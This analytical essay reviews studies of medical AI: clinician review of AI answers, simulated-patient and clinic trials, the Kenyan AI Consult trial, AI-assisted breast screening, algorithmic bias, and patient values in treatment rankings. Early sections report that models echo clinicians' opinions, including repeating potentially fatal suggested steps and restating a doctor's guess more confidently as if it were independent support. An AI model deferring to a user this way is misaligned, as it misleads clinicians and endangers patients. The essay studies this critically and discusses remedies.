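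Another three junior specialists and three residents had the AI's answers from the start. Their final scores ranged from 45.1% to 62.2%, so some beat the AI and others did considerably worse. They also agreed with it much less often than the first group did. Automation bias would lead us to expect the opposite, but with only eleven doctors in all, the difference may reflect who was in each group. Still, the residents scored much higher than residents working without AI, who got only 23.4% right.

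A doctor who gives her opinion first can also change the AI's answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight models, with and without a clinician's reasoning attached. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses contained the right one, the models were 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it in their own. When the list left it out, they were 5.4 points less likely to include it, and for GPT-4o, an older model, the drop was almost 30 points. The 20.4-point gain overstates the benefit, because the models could copy the right diagnosis from the clinician's list.

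On average, the models also repeated 32% of the misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Lopez and colleagues cut this to about 5% by running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Telling the models that the clinician was unsure also helped. Newer models with more time to reason were mostly less influenced by misleading suggestions, so this weakness may shrink.

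If our 67-year-old patient's doctor writes "probably acid reflux" in the notes and then asks an AI for a second opinion, the AI may repeat her opinion in more confident language, and she would mistake this for independent support. The software could instead record one answer before it reads her opinion and another afterwards. She could then see whether the answer changed, and whether a new fact or only her own opinion changed it.

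### When a reviewer helps

On the evidence so far, doctors who can freely change an AI's answers will probably lower its accuracy if it is clearly better than they are at the task, and raise it if they are better than the AI. The one senior specialist Huang and colleagues tested got 65.9% of the cases right without help, against 57.3% for PULSE. That difference could be chance, but a hospital would still do better to choose such a specialist as a reviewer than a resident. Many hospitals would find this expensive, since AI was supposed to save senior specialists' time.

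A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still help if she has information the software lacks, such as a patient's bad knee that rules out a treadmill test. An insurer's reviewer is usually less likely to have such information, because she works from much the same file as the software.

A reviewer can also catch an AI's advice to act too early. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians reviewed an AI's recommendations. One of them rejected its advice to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a second test had confirmed that the patient needed it. The physicians mostly used the AI to fill gaps in their plans, and very few of their changes made a plan worse. A study of only nine physicians is weak evidence, but a reviewer can check for premature action without redoing the whole diagnosis.

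Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having a person check all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. They warn that this is a correlation, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. In the case of the 67-year-old, software might read the scan while her doctor finds out which treatment she could accept, and neither would redo the other's work.

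Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines all 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and argues that the earlier, pessimistic result came partly from experiments that paid too little attention to human learning. This is a fair criticism of short experiments, but many clinics also give reviewers little chance to learn. An emergency doctor who overrules the AI and sends a patient home may never hear what happened next. Hospitals would have to collect the outcomes of overrides and show them to the reviewers responsible.

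Explanations from the AI are a less reliable remedy. People gained more in experiments where the AI gave explanations, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. But in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), described by Bokov and colleagues, deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation did not solve the problem. A convincing explanation can persuade a doctor to accept a wrong answer as well as a right one.

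Proving that a reviewer helps becomes harder as the AI improves. An AI that is wrong in 2% of cases makes only about 20 errors in 1,000 cases. If a reviewer corrects six of them, the true share of AI errors she corrects (c) could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would give a hospital many more errors for estimating c. The hospital would have to intercept any planted errors the reviewers missed before a patient came to harm, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

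A second AI could also do the checking. Wu and colleagues found that when one model reviewed another's treatment plan, the result was often better than what either model produced alone, if the final reviewer was a strong model. Having a model review a different model's work was 2.6 percentage points better than having it review its own, probably because different models make somewhat different mistakes. Such a check takes seconds, so d would be close to zero. Anyone who wants a human reviewer only to catch errors would need to show that the reviewer catches more errors than a second model would, or different ones.

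## Does AI's speed and test accuracy lead to better outcomes for patients?

An accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes her care and the change benefits her. Researchers who study the quality of care separate process (what clinicians do) from outcome (what happens to the patient), a distinction the physician Avedis Donabedian made famous in 1966. Diagnostic accuracy, good notes and agreement with guidelines are measures of process, while survival, symptoms and unplanned return visits are outcomes.

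An AI could do very well on a test and barely change the results of a clinical trial. As a made-up example, suppose doctors would misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients, and an AI prevents half of those errors. If the right diagnosis changes the treatment for 25 of those 50 patients, 15 of the 25 take the new treatment, and 5 of the 15 benefit from it, then halving the error rate has helped 5 patients in 1,000.

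### Simulated patients

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent called MIRA on the records of 574 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. Each patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lungs. For each case, MIRA questioned a second AI, which played the patient using the history in the notes. MIRA then ordered tests through a simulated records system, made a diagnosis, prescribed drugs and arranged admission.

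MIRA got 88.9% of the diagnoses right, from 98.6% for appendicitis down to 72.4% for pneumonia. Doctors worked through 311 of the same cases, using the same system and questioning the same simulated patient. On those cases MIRA scored 87.8%, against 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group of six that included four residents. (Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release, mistakenly gives the 78.1% to a panel of six.)

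Some of that gap may come from the study's set-up. The system offered 246 separate blood tests and no ready-made panels, whereas a hospital doctor can usually order a dozen common tests at once. The board-certified physicians requested 28% of the blood tests in the original records and MIRA requested 51%. This difference may partly reflect how much time the physicians were willing to spend selecting tests individually. MIRA also recorded 95% of the medicines that patients took at home, while the physicians recorded 12.5%. The supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* attributes this difference mainly to emergency doctors' habit of leaving the medicine list until later, and warns against treating it as proof that AI is superior.

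In a separate test on 80 constructed cases, MIRA admitted every patient who needed a hospital bed. It also admitted 6 of 20 patients with lung clots who could have gone home. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is safer than wrongly sending one home, but a hospital that followed MIRA's advice would need more beds.

The other large simulation of 2026 again tested Google's AMIE with actors as patients, but this time AMIE had to manage their illnesses over several visits. According to Nature Asia, the study compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios in five specialties. AMIE's management was as good as the physicians' overall, its choices of tests and treatments were more precise, and its plans stayed closer to guidelines. The last result is the least surprising, because AMIE consults guidelines as it works and the researchers designed the scenarios to reflect them. The actors'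 illnesses followed a script, so the test can't show whether the treatments would have worked.

MIRA's planning tool ran on o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, and AMIE ran on Google's Gemini. Much stronger models have been released since, so current systems would probably score higher on the same tests, but higher scores would not make the tests more like real care.

### Who prepared the cases

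Vinay Prasad objects that humans prepared the cases on which AI does well. Before a case reaches the software, someone has decided which symptoms to record and which findings matter.

When MIRA ordered a physical examination, it received the findings of a doctor who had examined the patient. When it ordered a scan, it received a radiologist's written report. If it ordered a test that the hospital had never run, it got no result, which could have been a clue to what the original doctors suspected.

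Ferber's team also kept only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department matched their main diagnosis at discharge, so that each case would be solvable with the information from the first day. This removed the patients whose doctors were wrong at first, such as someone whose lung clot was mistaken for pneumonia, and these are the patients who most need a better diagnostician. It also means that the doctors who treated the 574 patients had roughly the right diagnosis early on in every case, while MIRA missed about one in nine. The comparison is unfair because those doctors could see and touch the patient, but it suggests that the written record leaves out things that matter.

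Topol makes a similar complaint about MIRA and AMIE in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*. He calls the cases "clean" and says real medicine typically involves incomplete and conflicting data. He also notes that AMIE's simulated visits were two days apart, which few patients could arrange with a real doctor.

The doctors in these studies worked from the same prepared cases as the AI, so preparation alone cannot explain why the AI did better. The results are weaker evidence of what would happen in a clinic, because doctors may be better than AI at noticing what a prepared case leaves out.

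The *Science* study by Peter Brodeur and colleagues is a better reply to Prasad, because o1-preview beat the two attending doctors on emergency records that nobody had cleaned up. Its lead was largest at triage, when the records contained the least information, and had shrunk by the time patients were admitted to hospital. But a nurse or doctor had still spoken to each patient and written the notes. A full reply to Prasad would need a test in which the AI gathers the facts from patients itself.

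### A clinic where a doctor watched

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched the patient's screen over a video call throughout each chat, ready to step in.

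The study's most widely quoted figure, 90%, is easy to misread. It is the share of cases (88 of the 98 analysed) in which AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis or something very close to it. That diagnosis was among the first three in 75% of cases and at the top in 56%. If an AI had to choose one diagnosis and act on it, 56% would be the relevant number. A list of seven is useful to a doctor who can narrow it down, but much less useful to a patient on her own.

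The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later. In 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed that diagnosis, so they were scoring AMIE against a clinician's judgement. Many of those clinicians had seen AMIE's list before deciding, though 16 of the 60 who returned a survey said they'd had no chance to read it. If AMIE suggested a muscle strain and the doctor agreed without testing, the researchers would count AMIE as correct. AMIE did score somewhat higher on the untested cases, which could be because its list influenced the clinicians or because those illnesses were simpler.

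Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans as about equal in quality to the clinicians', although they found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. This is impressive for a system that worked only from a chat. However, most of the clinicians could build on AMIE's work, so the comparison was not between independent assessments.

The supervising physicians never had to stop any of the 100 chats. The true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 in 100, which would be a lot of patients in a busy clinic. Supervisors spoke to the patient three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

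The patients were also an easier group than a clinic normally sees. The researchers excluded emergencies, mental health problems, known pregnancies and people whose main language wasn't English, and the participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. The study shows that a supervised AI can take a usable history from real people. It doesn't show whether any of them recovered faster because of it, since every patient used AMIE and there was no comparison group.

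### Nearly 40,000 visits in Nairobi

To find out whether AI helps patients, researchers have to compare patients treated with and without it. The largest such comparisons for LLMs come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who usually have a three-year diploma, provide most of the care. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its records system. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what the clinician types, but the clinician makes every decision. A green signal means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

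*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These clinicians also seemed to learn from it, as the share of their visits that initially set off a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

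When Penda telephoned patients after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance. Even if it was real, it would be small next to the improvement in the records, which showed that clinicians with the tool avoided about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. About one more patient would have felt better for every 14 errors avoided.

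Some of the improvement in the records may also come from more complete notes rather than better care. A clinician who adds a missing detail after a prompt from the software will look more careful to a reviewer, whether or not the patient's treatment changes. When Korom's team had LLMs rate the same visits, the LLMs' ratings showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did (22% fewer treatment errors according to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model). This difference is a reason for caution about the many studies in which software grades the answers. The researchers all worked for Penda, OpenAI or Nairobi County, and both Penda and OpenAI had an interest in the result.

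### A randomised trial in the same clinics

In June 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reported the results of the Kenyan trial that Sumant Ranji cites against the *JAMA* article. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 patients, and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted a treatment failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

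Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. As in the earlier study, the records improved. A panel of family physicians was more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool.

The raw failure rate was very slightly higher in the AI Consult group, but after adjustment the group had 23% lower odds of failure. Neither difference is statistically significant. The two results can differ because the groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the others. If failures are more common at such a clinic, the AI group's raw rate rises for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing patients within the same clinic avoids this, and in 14 of the 16 clinics the estimate favoured AI Consult. The adjusted figure is therefore better, though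 still uncertain.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to be large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Few treatments in ordinary primary care have an effect that large, and advice that clinicians are free to ignore was unlikely to. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more.

A fall from 20 failures per 1,000 patients to 15 would be worthwhile. It would prevent one failure for every 200 patients, and because the tool cost about 4 cents per patient to run, each failure prevented would cost about $8 in computing. But researchers would need about 32,000 patients to detect such a fall reliably, according to the standard formula and the trial's own allowance for similarities among one clinician's patients. A trial of this size had roughly a one in three chance of detecting it,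 so the result is good evidence against a dramatic benefit but not against a modest one.

The trial provides even less evidence about serious harm. In the control group, 17 patients died or went into hospital, compared with 14 in the AI group. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, researchers might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on events this rare.

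Several other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Penda already audited its clinicians and had used simpler software for years to keep them to guidelines, so it had less room to improve than most clinics. Its clinicians had also had access to an earlier version of AI Consult since 2024, and some in the control group may have remembered what they learned from it. GPT-4o was not OpenAI's strongest model even when the trial began. Penda had chosen it for the earlier study partly because it answered quickly, since clinicians find it awkward to use advice that arrives after they have explained the plan to the patient.

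### Would the AI have done better alone?

The trial gives some support to the idea that clinicians wasted good advice. The panel examined 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red warning and judged the advice wholly or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of cases.

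Those figures give some reason to doubt that clinicians know when to overrule an AI. Still, they don't show that patients would have recovered more often if AI Consult had made the final decisions. Good advice doesn't always prevent a treatment failure, and a red warning may mean only that the clinician hasn't recorded the patient's temperature or blood pressure. AI Consult's only information about the patients was also what the clinicians had typed, so it couldn't have replaced them unless another system questioned and examined the patients.

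### Why better records may not mean healthier patients

The Kenyan trial supports Ranji's warning about process measures more than its headline result suggests. The panel's ratings of the notes rose, but the researchers found no improvement in the few specific actions they also checked. Clinicians with AI Consult were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, to diagnose high blood pressure, or to start treatment for it. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. But the tool also let clinicians copy its suggestions into their notes, which can improve a note without changing the care.

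Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, gives another explanation in the University of Birmingham's account: many people who visit a primary care clinic have something that will clear up anyway. A clinician can reason better about a cold without changing the patient's outcome. On this view, better reasoning mainly benefits the few patients with something serious, and an average over all patients will hide that benefit.

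Fourteen days is long enough to see whether an infection clears, but too short to see whether someone with high blood pressure avoids a stroke. If an AI correctly found that our 67-year-old's heart arteries were narrow, most of the benefit would come over the following years, so a telephone call two weeks later would not detect it.

For some decisions, process is a good measure. Trials have shown that certain treatments save lives, so if an AI gets more of the right patients onto one of them, nobody needs to prove the benefit from scratch. Ranji's objection is strongest where the link between process and outcome is a guess, as with the quality of a list of diagnoses or the completeness of a note.

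### One reader instead of two

Breast screening provides better evidence that AI can safely take over part of a doctor's work. In MASAI, a Swedish trial led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, about 106,000 women had mammograms. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. For the other half, AI software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see. One radiologist then read each mammogram that scored 9 or less, and two read each one that scored 10.

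Using the software cut the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Radiologists who used it found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, and raised about the same proportion of false alarms.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily help more women, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Many of these are cancers that radiologists missed. In 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000).

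That difference could be due to chance, because the plausible range for the AI group's rate ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. But the trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. The radiologists did far fewer readings without missing noticeably more cancers, which is useful even if the software didn't lower the rate.

Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists would probably have found some of the other 65 at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many women live longer because of the extra detections.

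At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial didn't test autonomous AI. The software replaced the second reader for most women, which is much less risky than replacing the only reader. It made one decision by itself, which was how many radiologists would read each mammogram. To test autonomy, researchers would have to run a trial in which nobody reads the mammograms with the lowest risk scores, and count the interval cancers among the women whose mammograms went unread.

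### When saved time shortens a wait

Fewer readings mean less work for radiologists, but patients wait less only if the radiologists were what they were waiting for. The simplest model of a queue gives a rough idea of when this is so. If a department can report μ scans an hour and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to report is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

Speed helps most where a department is close to capacity. If 9.5 scans arrive an hour and the department can process 10, each scan takes two hours on average, including the wait. If AI raises the capacity to 12, the average falls to 24 minutes. But if only 5 scans arrive an hour, the same improvement cuts the average from 12 minutes to about 9.

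A hospital can also use the spare capacity to do more scans. For instance, the radiologists who read scans for lung clots came to read nearly twice as many per month after the software arrived. This may let more patients get scans without giving anyone a result sooner.

AI Consult saved no time in the Kenyan trial. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and if anything visits were slightly longer with the tool. Patients in the Boston study talked to AMIE days before their appointment, but they still had to wait for the appointment. Halfway through that study, AMIE had become so slow that the researchers switched it to a lighter version of Gemini.

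Minutes matter in a suspected stroke, so software that reads the scan faster could directly reduce the harm. But if our patient with the tight chest has to wait three weeks for a scan, software that reads it in seconds will save her a few hours at most. She might gain more from software that approved the scan on the day her doctor requested it, since her insurer may otherwise take up to a week to answer.

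## Can AI judge the individual patient?

Doctors often object to medical AI by saying that every patient is different. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar objection to statistics. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport argued that he either will or won't, and that anyone who knew all the causes in his life could say which.

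Allport was right that a percentage describes a group, but nobody knows all the causes in a patient's life. If the 67-year-old with the tight chest resembles a group in which 30% have narrowed arteries, then 30% is a reasonable estimate until somebody learns more about her. Her doctor also relies on a group, the patients the doctor has treated or read about, and may remember them badly. So differences between people don't by themselves favour a human over an AI.

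The objection that every patient is different is stronger when it is more specific. It may mean that the record lacks a decisive fact, that the AI learned from people unlike this patient, or that this patient has different goals for treatment. These problems need different remedies, and a human judge isn't always the right one.

### A decisive fact that the software lacks

Paul Meehl's comparisons of clinicians and formulas mostly favoured the formulas, but he also described the best-known exception. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would disregard the formula.

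A broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because anyone can verify the injury and it almost settles the question. It is also rare enough that the formula's builders had no reason to include it. Our patient's bad knee is similar, since it rules out the treadmill test that her insurer's criteria require. A feeling that she "doesn't seem like a heart patient" is a much weaker reason to override.

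Meehl also warned that people see broken legs too often. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), which he wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, argues that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. Before reviewers override the software, a hospital could require them to write down what fact it lacked. That would stop some bad overrides, but it would also stop a doctor who has noticed something she can't yet name, like the supervisor in Chida's story who saw a patient looking at the floor. A better rule might let a doctor with a hunch ask the patient another question, and override the software only if the answer justifies it.

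Unlike Meehl's formulas, an LLM can read that the professor broke his leg and change its prediction. But someone has to give it that information, and patients often don't know which of their symptoms are important.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary people get medical help from an LLM. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of patients, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three LLMs, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

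LLMs given the full description named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group named relevant conditions more often than the people who used LLMs, and did about as well as them at choosing what to do.

The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. In roughly a quarter of cases, the right answer was lost before that point, because the participant left something out or the model misunderstood. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that lacked necessary information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. But more right answers were lost afterward, when participants left a relevant condition that the model had mentioned out of their answers. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which a third were correct,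 and participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

So missing facts explain only part of the result. The rest comes from people who were given the right answer and still made a poor final decision. A supporter of autonomous AI could cite this as evidence for letting the software decide.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler fairly object that the participants were relaying someone else's case. A person with a real headache can answer a question that the written description doesn't cover, and has more reason to concentrate than a volunteer paid £2.25. But doctors had written the descriptions, so participants had a clearer account of the symptoms than many patients could give. The control group worked from the same descriptions, so the objection doesn't explain why people with an LLM did no better than people without one.

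The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The experiment ran in autumn 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and current models may be much better at asking for missing information. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with an LLM playing each participant. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did. The scenarios that were hard for real people also weren't reliably hard for the simulated ones. This is a reason to doubt tests like MIRA's, in which a second AI played the patient.

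Bean's participants largely had to decide for themselves what to mention, whereas Google designed AMIE to take a medical history. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios, with actors playing the patients over text chat. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26.

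In the same paper, AMIE diagnosed about equally well from the physicians' conversations as from its own. The physicians had apparently obtained the useful facts, so AMIE's advantage seems to have come from interpreting them better, not from finding out more. The physicians were also working by text, which few doctors are used to, and the actors knew their symptoms and answered readily. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can question a cooperative patient about as well as a doctor can by text. A frightened patient, or one who is hiding how much she drinks, might be harder for both.

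### Patients unlike those in the data

An AI can be right on average and still be wrong often for one group of patients. Suppose it is right for 95% of one group of 900 patients and 65% of another group of 100. Its overall accuracy is 92%, and a hospital that checks only that figure will not notice that the AI is wrong for 35% of the smaller group.

The best-known real case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But as KFF explains, the US health system has spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable conditions, because Black patients have had worse access to care. Black patients therefore received the same scores as healthier white patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the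 health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients, but its developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. KFF points out that the same error can affect poor patients of any race whenever software treats past spending as a measure of need.

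Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but Obermeyer's team found that their choices corrected only a small part of the bias, far less than an algorithm that predicted illness would have. This isn't surprising, because a doctor who looks at one patient's score can't see that thousands of similar patients have scores that are too low.

AI can also assess patients more individually than doctors' standard measures do. Doctors grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays, and Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson and colleagues tested whether the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress. They trained a model to predict from the X-ray how much pain the patient reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. The standard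 grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's predictions accounted for 43%.

So the X-rays contained signs of a painful knee that the grading system missed. According to KFF, such a model could give more patients access to knee surgery. Pierson's team did not test whether surgery would relieve these patients' pain. The team found that the model depended on training data from a racially and economically diverse group of patients.

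Treatment advice is harder to check than this, because there is often no independent standard of the right answer. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) discusses Watson for Oncology, an older IBM system that specialists at one New York hospital trained to rank cancer treatments. Its suggestions matched those of local cancer doctors 83% of the time in a Thai study and about 40% of the time in studies from South Korea. Some of the disagreement in Thailand arose because local doctors preferred guidelines from outside the United States, especially for stomach cancer. Di Nucci and his co-authors point out that these figures can't show whether Watson was better than the doctors, since a better system would have to disagree with them sometimes.

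For some patients there will never be enough data. Just 20 common conditions can occur in more than a million combinations. Clinical trials usually exclude people with several illnesses, and guidelines tend to cover one illness at a time, so both doctors and AI have to extrapolate when treating or assessing such patients.

For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), Cooper, Haroon and colleagues interviewed 20 British clinicians, mostly general practitioners, about caring for people with several long-term conditions. They asked each to imagine using an AI tool to help choose a drug, in most cases an antidepressant for Janet, a fictional patient with physical and mental illnesses. All 20 expected AI to cope with many factors at once, and 13 thought it would make decisions safer or better. But 16 wanted an experienced clinician and an informed patient to oversee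 any decision, and half believed that AI couldn't match their skill at picking up cues, such as a depressed patient sounding brighter on the telephone.

These forecasts are weak evidence about what AI can do, because they come from people who mostly had little or no experience of AI in health care and concern a tool that was still in development. The researchers interviewed clinicians, not patients, so the study isn't evidence of what patients want either. It is more useful for understanding why the work is hard. One doctor described trying to weigh depression against kidney failure in a ten-minute appointment and concluded, "There is no answer there." Better data could help him learn how likely each drug is to harm Janet's kidneys, but he still wouldn't know how much kidney damage she would risk to feel less depressed.

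### The same disease and a different choice

Two hypothetical patients, like the men with prostate cancer described earlier, have the same cancer and the same two treatments to choose from. Their chances after five years, which I made up for this example, are also the same.

| Treatment | Alive and independent | Alive but needing daily care | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 35% | 35% | 30% |
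| Gentler | 50% | 5% | 45% |

If a life with independence counts as 1, death counts as 0, and v is the value the patient gives to living with daily care, then the intensive treatment is worth 0.35 + 0.35v and the gentler one 0.50 + 0.05v. The intensive treatment is worth more if v is above 0.5.

The first person cares most about survival and sets v at 0.9, so she should choose the intensive treatment, which scores about 0.67 against 0.55 for the gentler one. The second cares most about independence and sets v at 0.2, so he should choose the gentler treatment, which scores 0.51 against 0.42. Software that ranked treatments by survival would put the intensive one first for both of them, in effect setting v at 1 for everybody.

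Watson sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red and ranked them by disease-free survival, roughly how long patients live without the cancer coming back. In *Computer knows best?*, the bioethicist McDougall (2019) objects that the individual patient's values did not determine the ranking, and that nothing encouraged doctors or patients to notice that it involved a value judgement. A patient could still reject the top option, but McDougall thinks the patient's values should shape the list from the start.

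McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" AI, which would consider what each patient wants before ranking the options. In the example, the software would ask both people how they felt about needing daily care and then give them different lists. She thinks such a system could even help doctors involve patients in decisions, which they often fail to do.

Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, objected that Watson was machine learning and not AI, and that confusing the two exaggerates the threat. This distinction matters little here, because a ranking needs some goal whatever we call the software. He also argued that such software could take account of patients' preferences better than overworked cancer doctors can. That may be true, but it suggests that McDougall's remedy is feasible, which is hardly a reason to reject it. McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical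 AI* (2019) that she sees opportunities in these systems as well as risks.

His third objection was that Watson gave advice, while the doctor and patient made the decision. He argued that respect for autonomy requires patients to take part in the decision, but not in preparing the evidence. He also worried that including a patient's wishes in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

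A table of chances like the one above fits his description of evidence, but a ranked list doesn't, because somebody had to choose what to rank by. Software could meet both concerns by showing the chances first, then a separate ranking based on the patient's answers. She could change an answer and see how the order changes.

Di Nucci later moved closer to McDougall's view. In a chapter with Jensen and Tupasela, he accepts that IBM made a contested goal the default by choosing disease-free survival. They add that developers are drawn to goals that are easy to measure. Survival is easier to measure than independence, so software may favour it for reasons unrelated to patients.

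Nobody can look up v in a medical record, and many people have never thought about it before they fall ill. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (McNeil et al., 1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 18% chose radiation when the results were described as survival rates, and 44% did when the same results were described as death rates. The wording affected physicians no less than others. So an AI or a doctor presenting the options can influence the patient without saying anything false. An AI would at least have time to ask the question both ways and tell the patient if her answer changed.

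Better predictions can sometimes remove the conflict. Suppose software finds that the second person is unusually fit and would have a 63% chance of living independently after the intensive treatment, and only a 7% chance of needing daily care. He should now choose that treatment too, by 0.64 to 0.51, although his values haven't changed. An apparent difference in values may come from a fact about the patient that nobody had worked out.

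An unconscious patient can't choose, so somebody, often a relative, has to guess what she would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled studies and found that these surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only 68% of the time. An AI that knew the patient's history and past statements might do better, and its prediction would be useful evidence for the relatives. But she would not have made the choice herself even if the prediction were accurate, which is some reason to leave the decision with a person she would have trusted.

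### Advice that nobody can explain

In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that very accurate AI could make it harder for patients to choose. If an AI becomes more reliable than doctors, doctors will have a professional duty to follow it unless they have a good reason not to. But they may not understand how it reached its conclusion. If so, they can't explain the conclusion to the patient or reason about it with them. Greater accuracy doesn't solve this problem, and could make it worse if the most accurate systems are also the hardest to understand.

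One answer is that medicine has long worked this way. Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors had evidence that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it did. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that people can have good grounds to trust an opaque system if it has proved reliable.

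I think this answers about half of the objection. The two cancer patients could choose sensibly from the table without knowing how the software calculated it, but they couldn't check whether the figures apply to them. Suppose the 35% chance of needing daily care depends partly on a note that the patient lives alone, but her daughter moved in last month. The patient can correct the note only if somebody tells her that it affected the estimate. Opacity therefore harms patients most when their records are wrong or incomplete.

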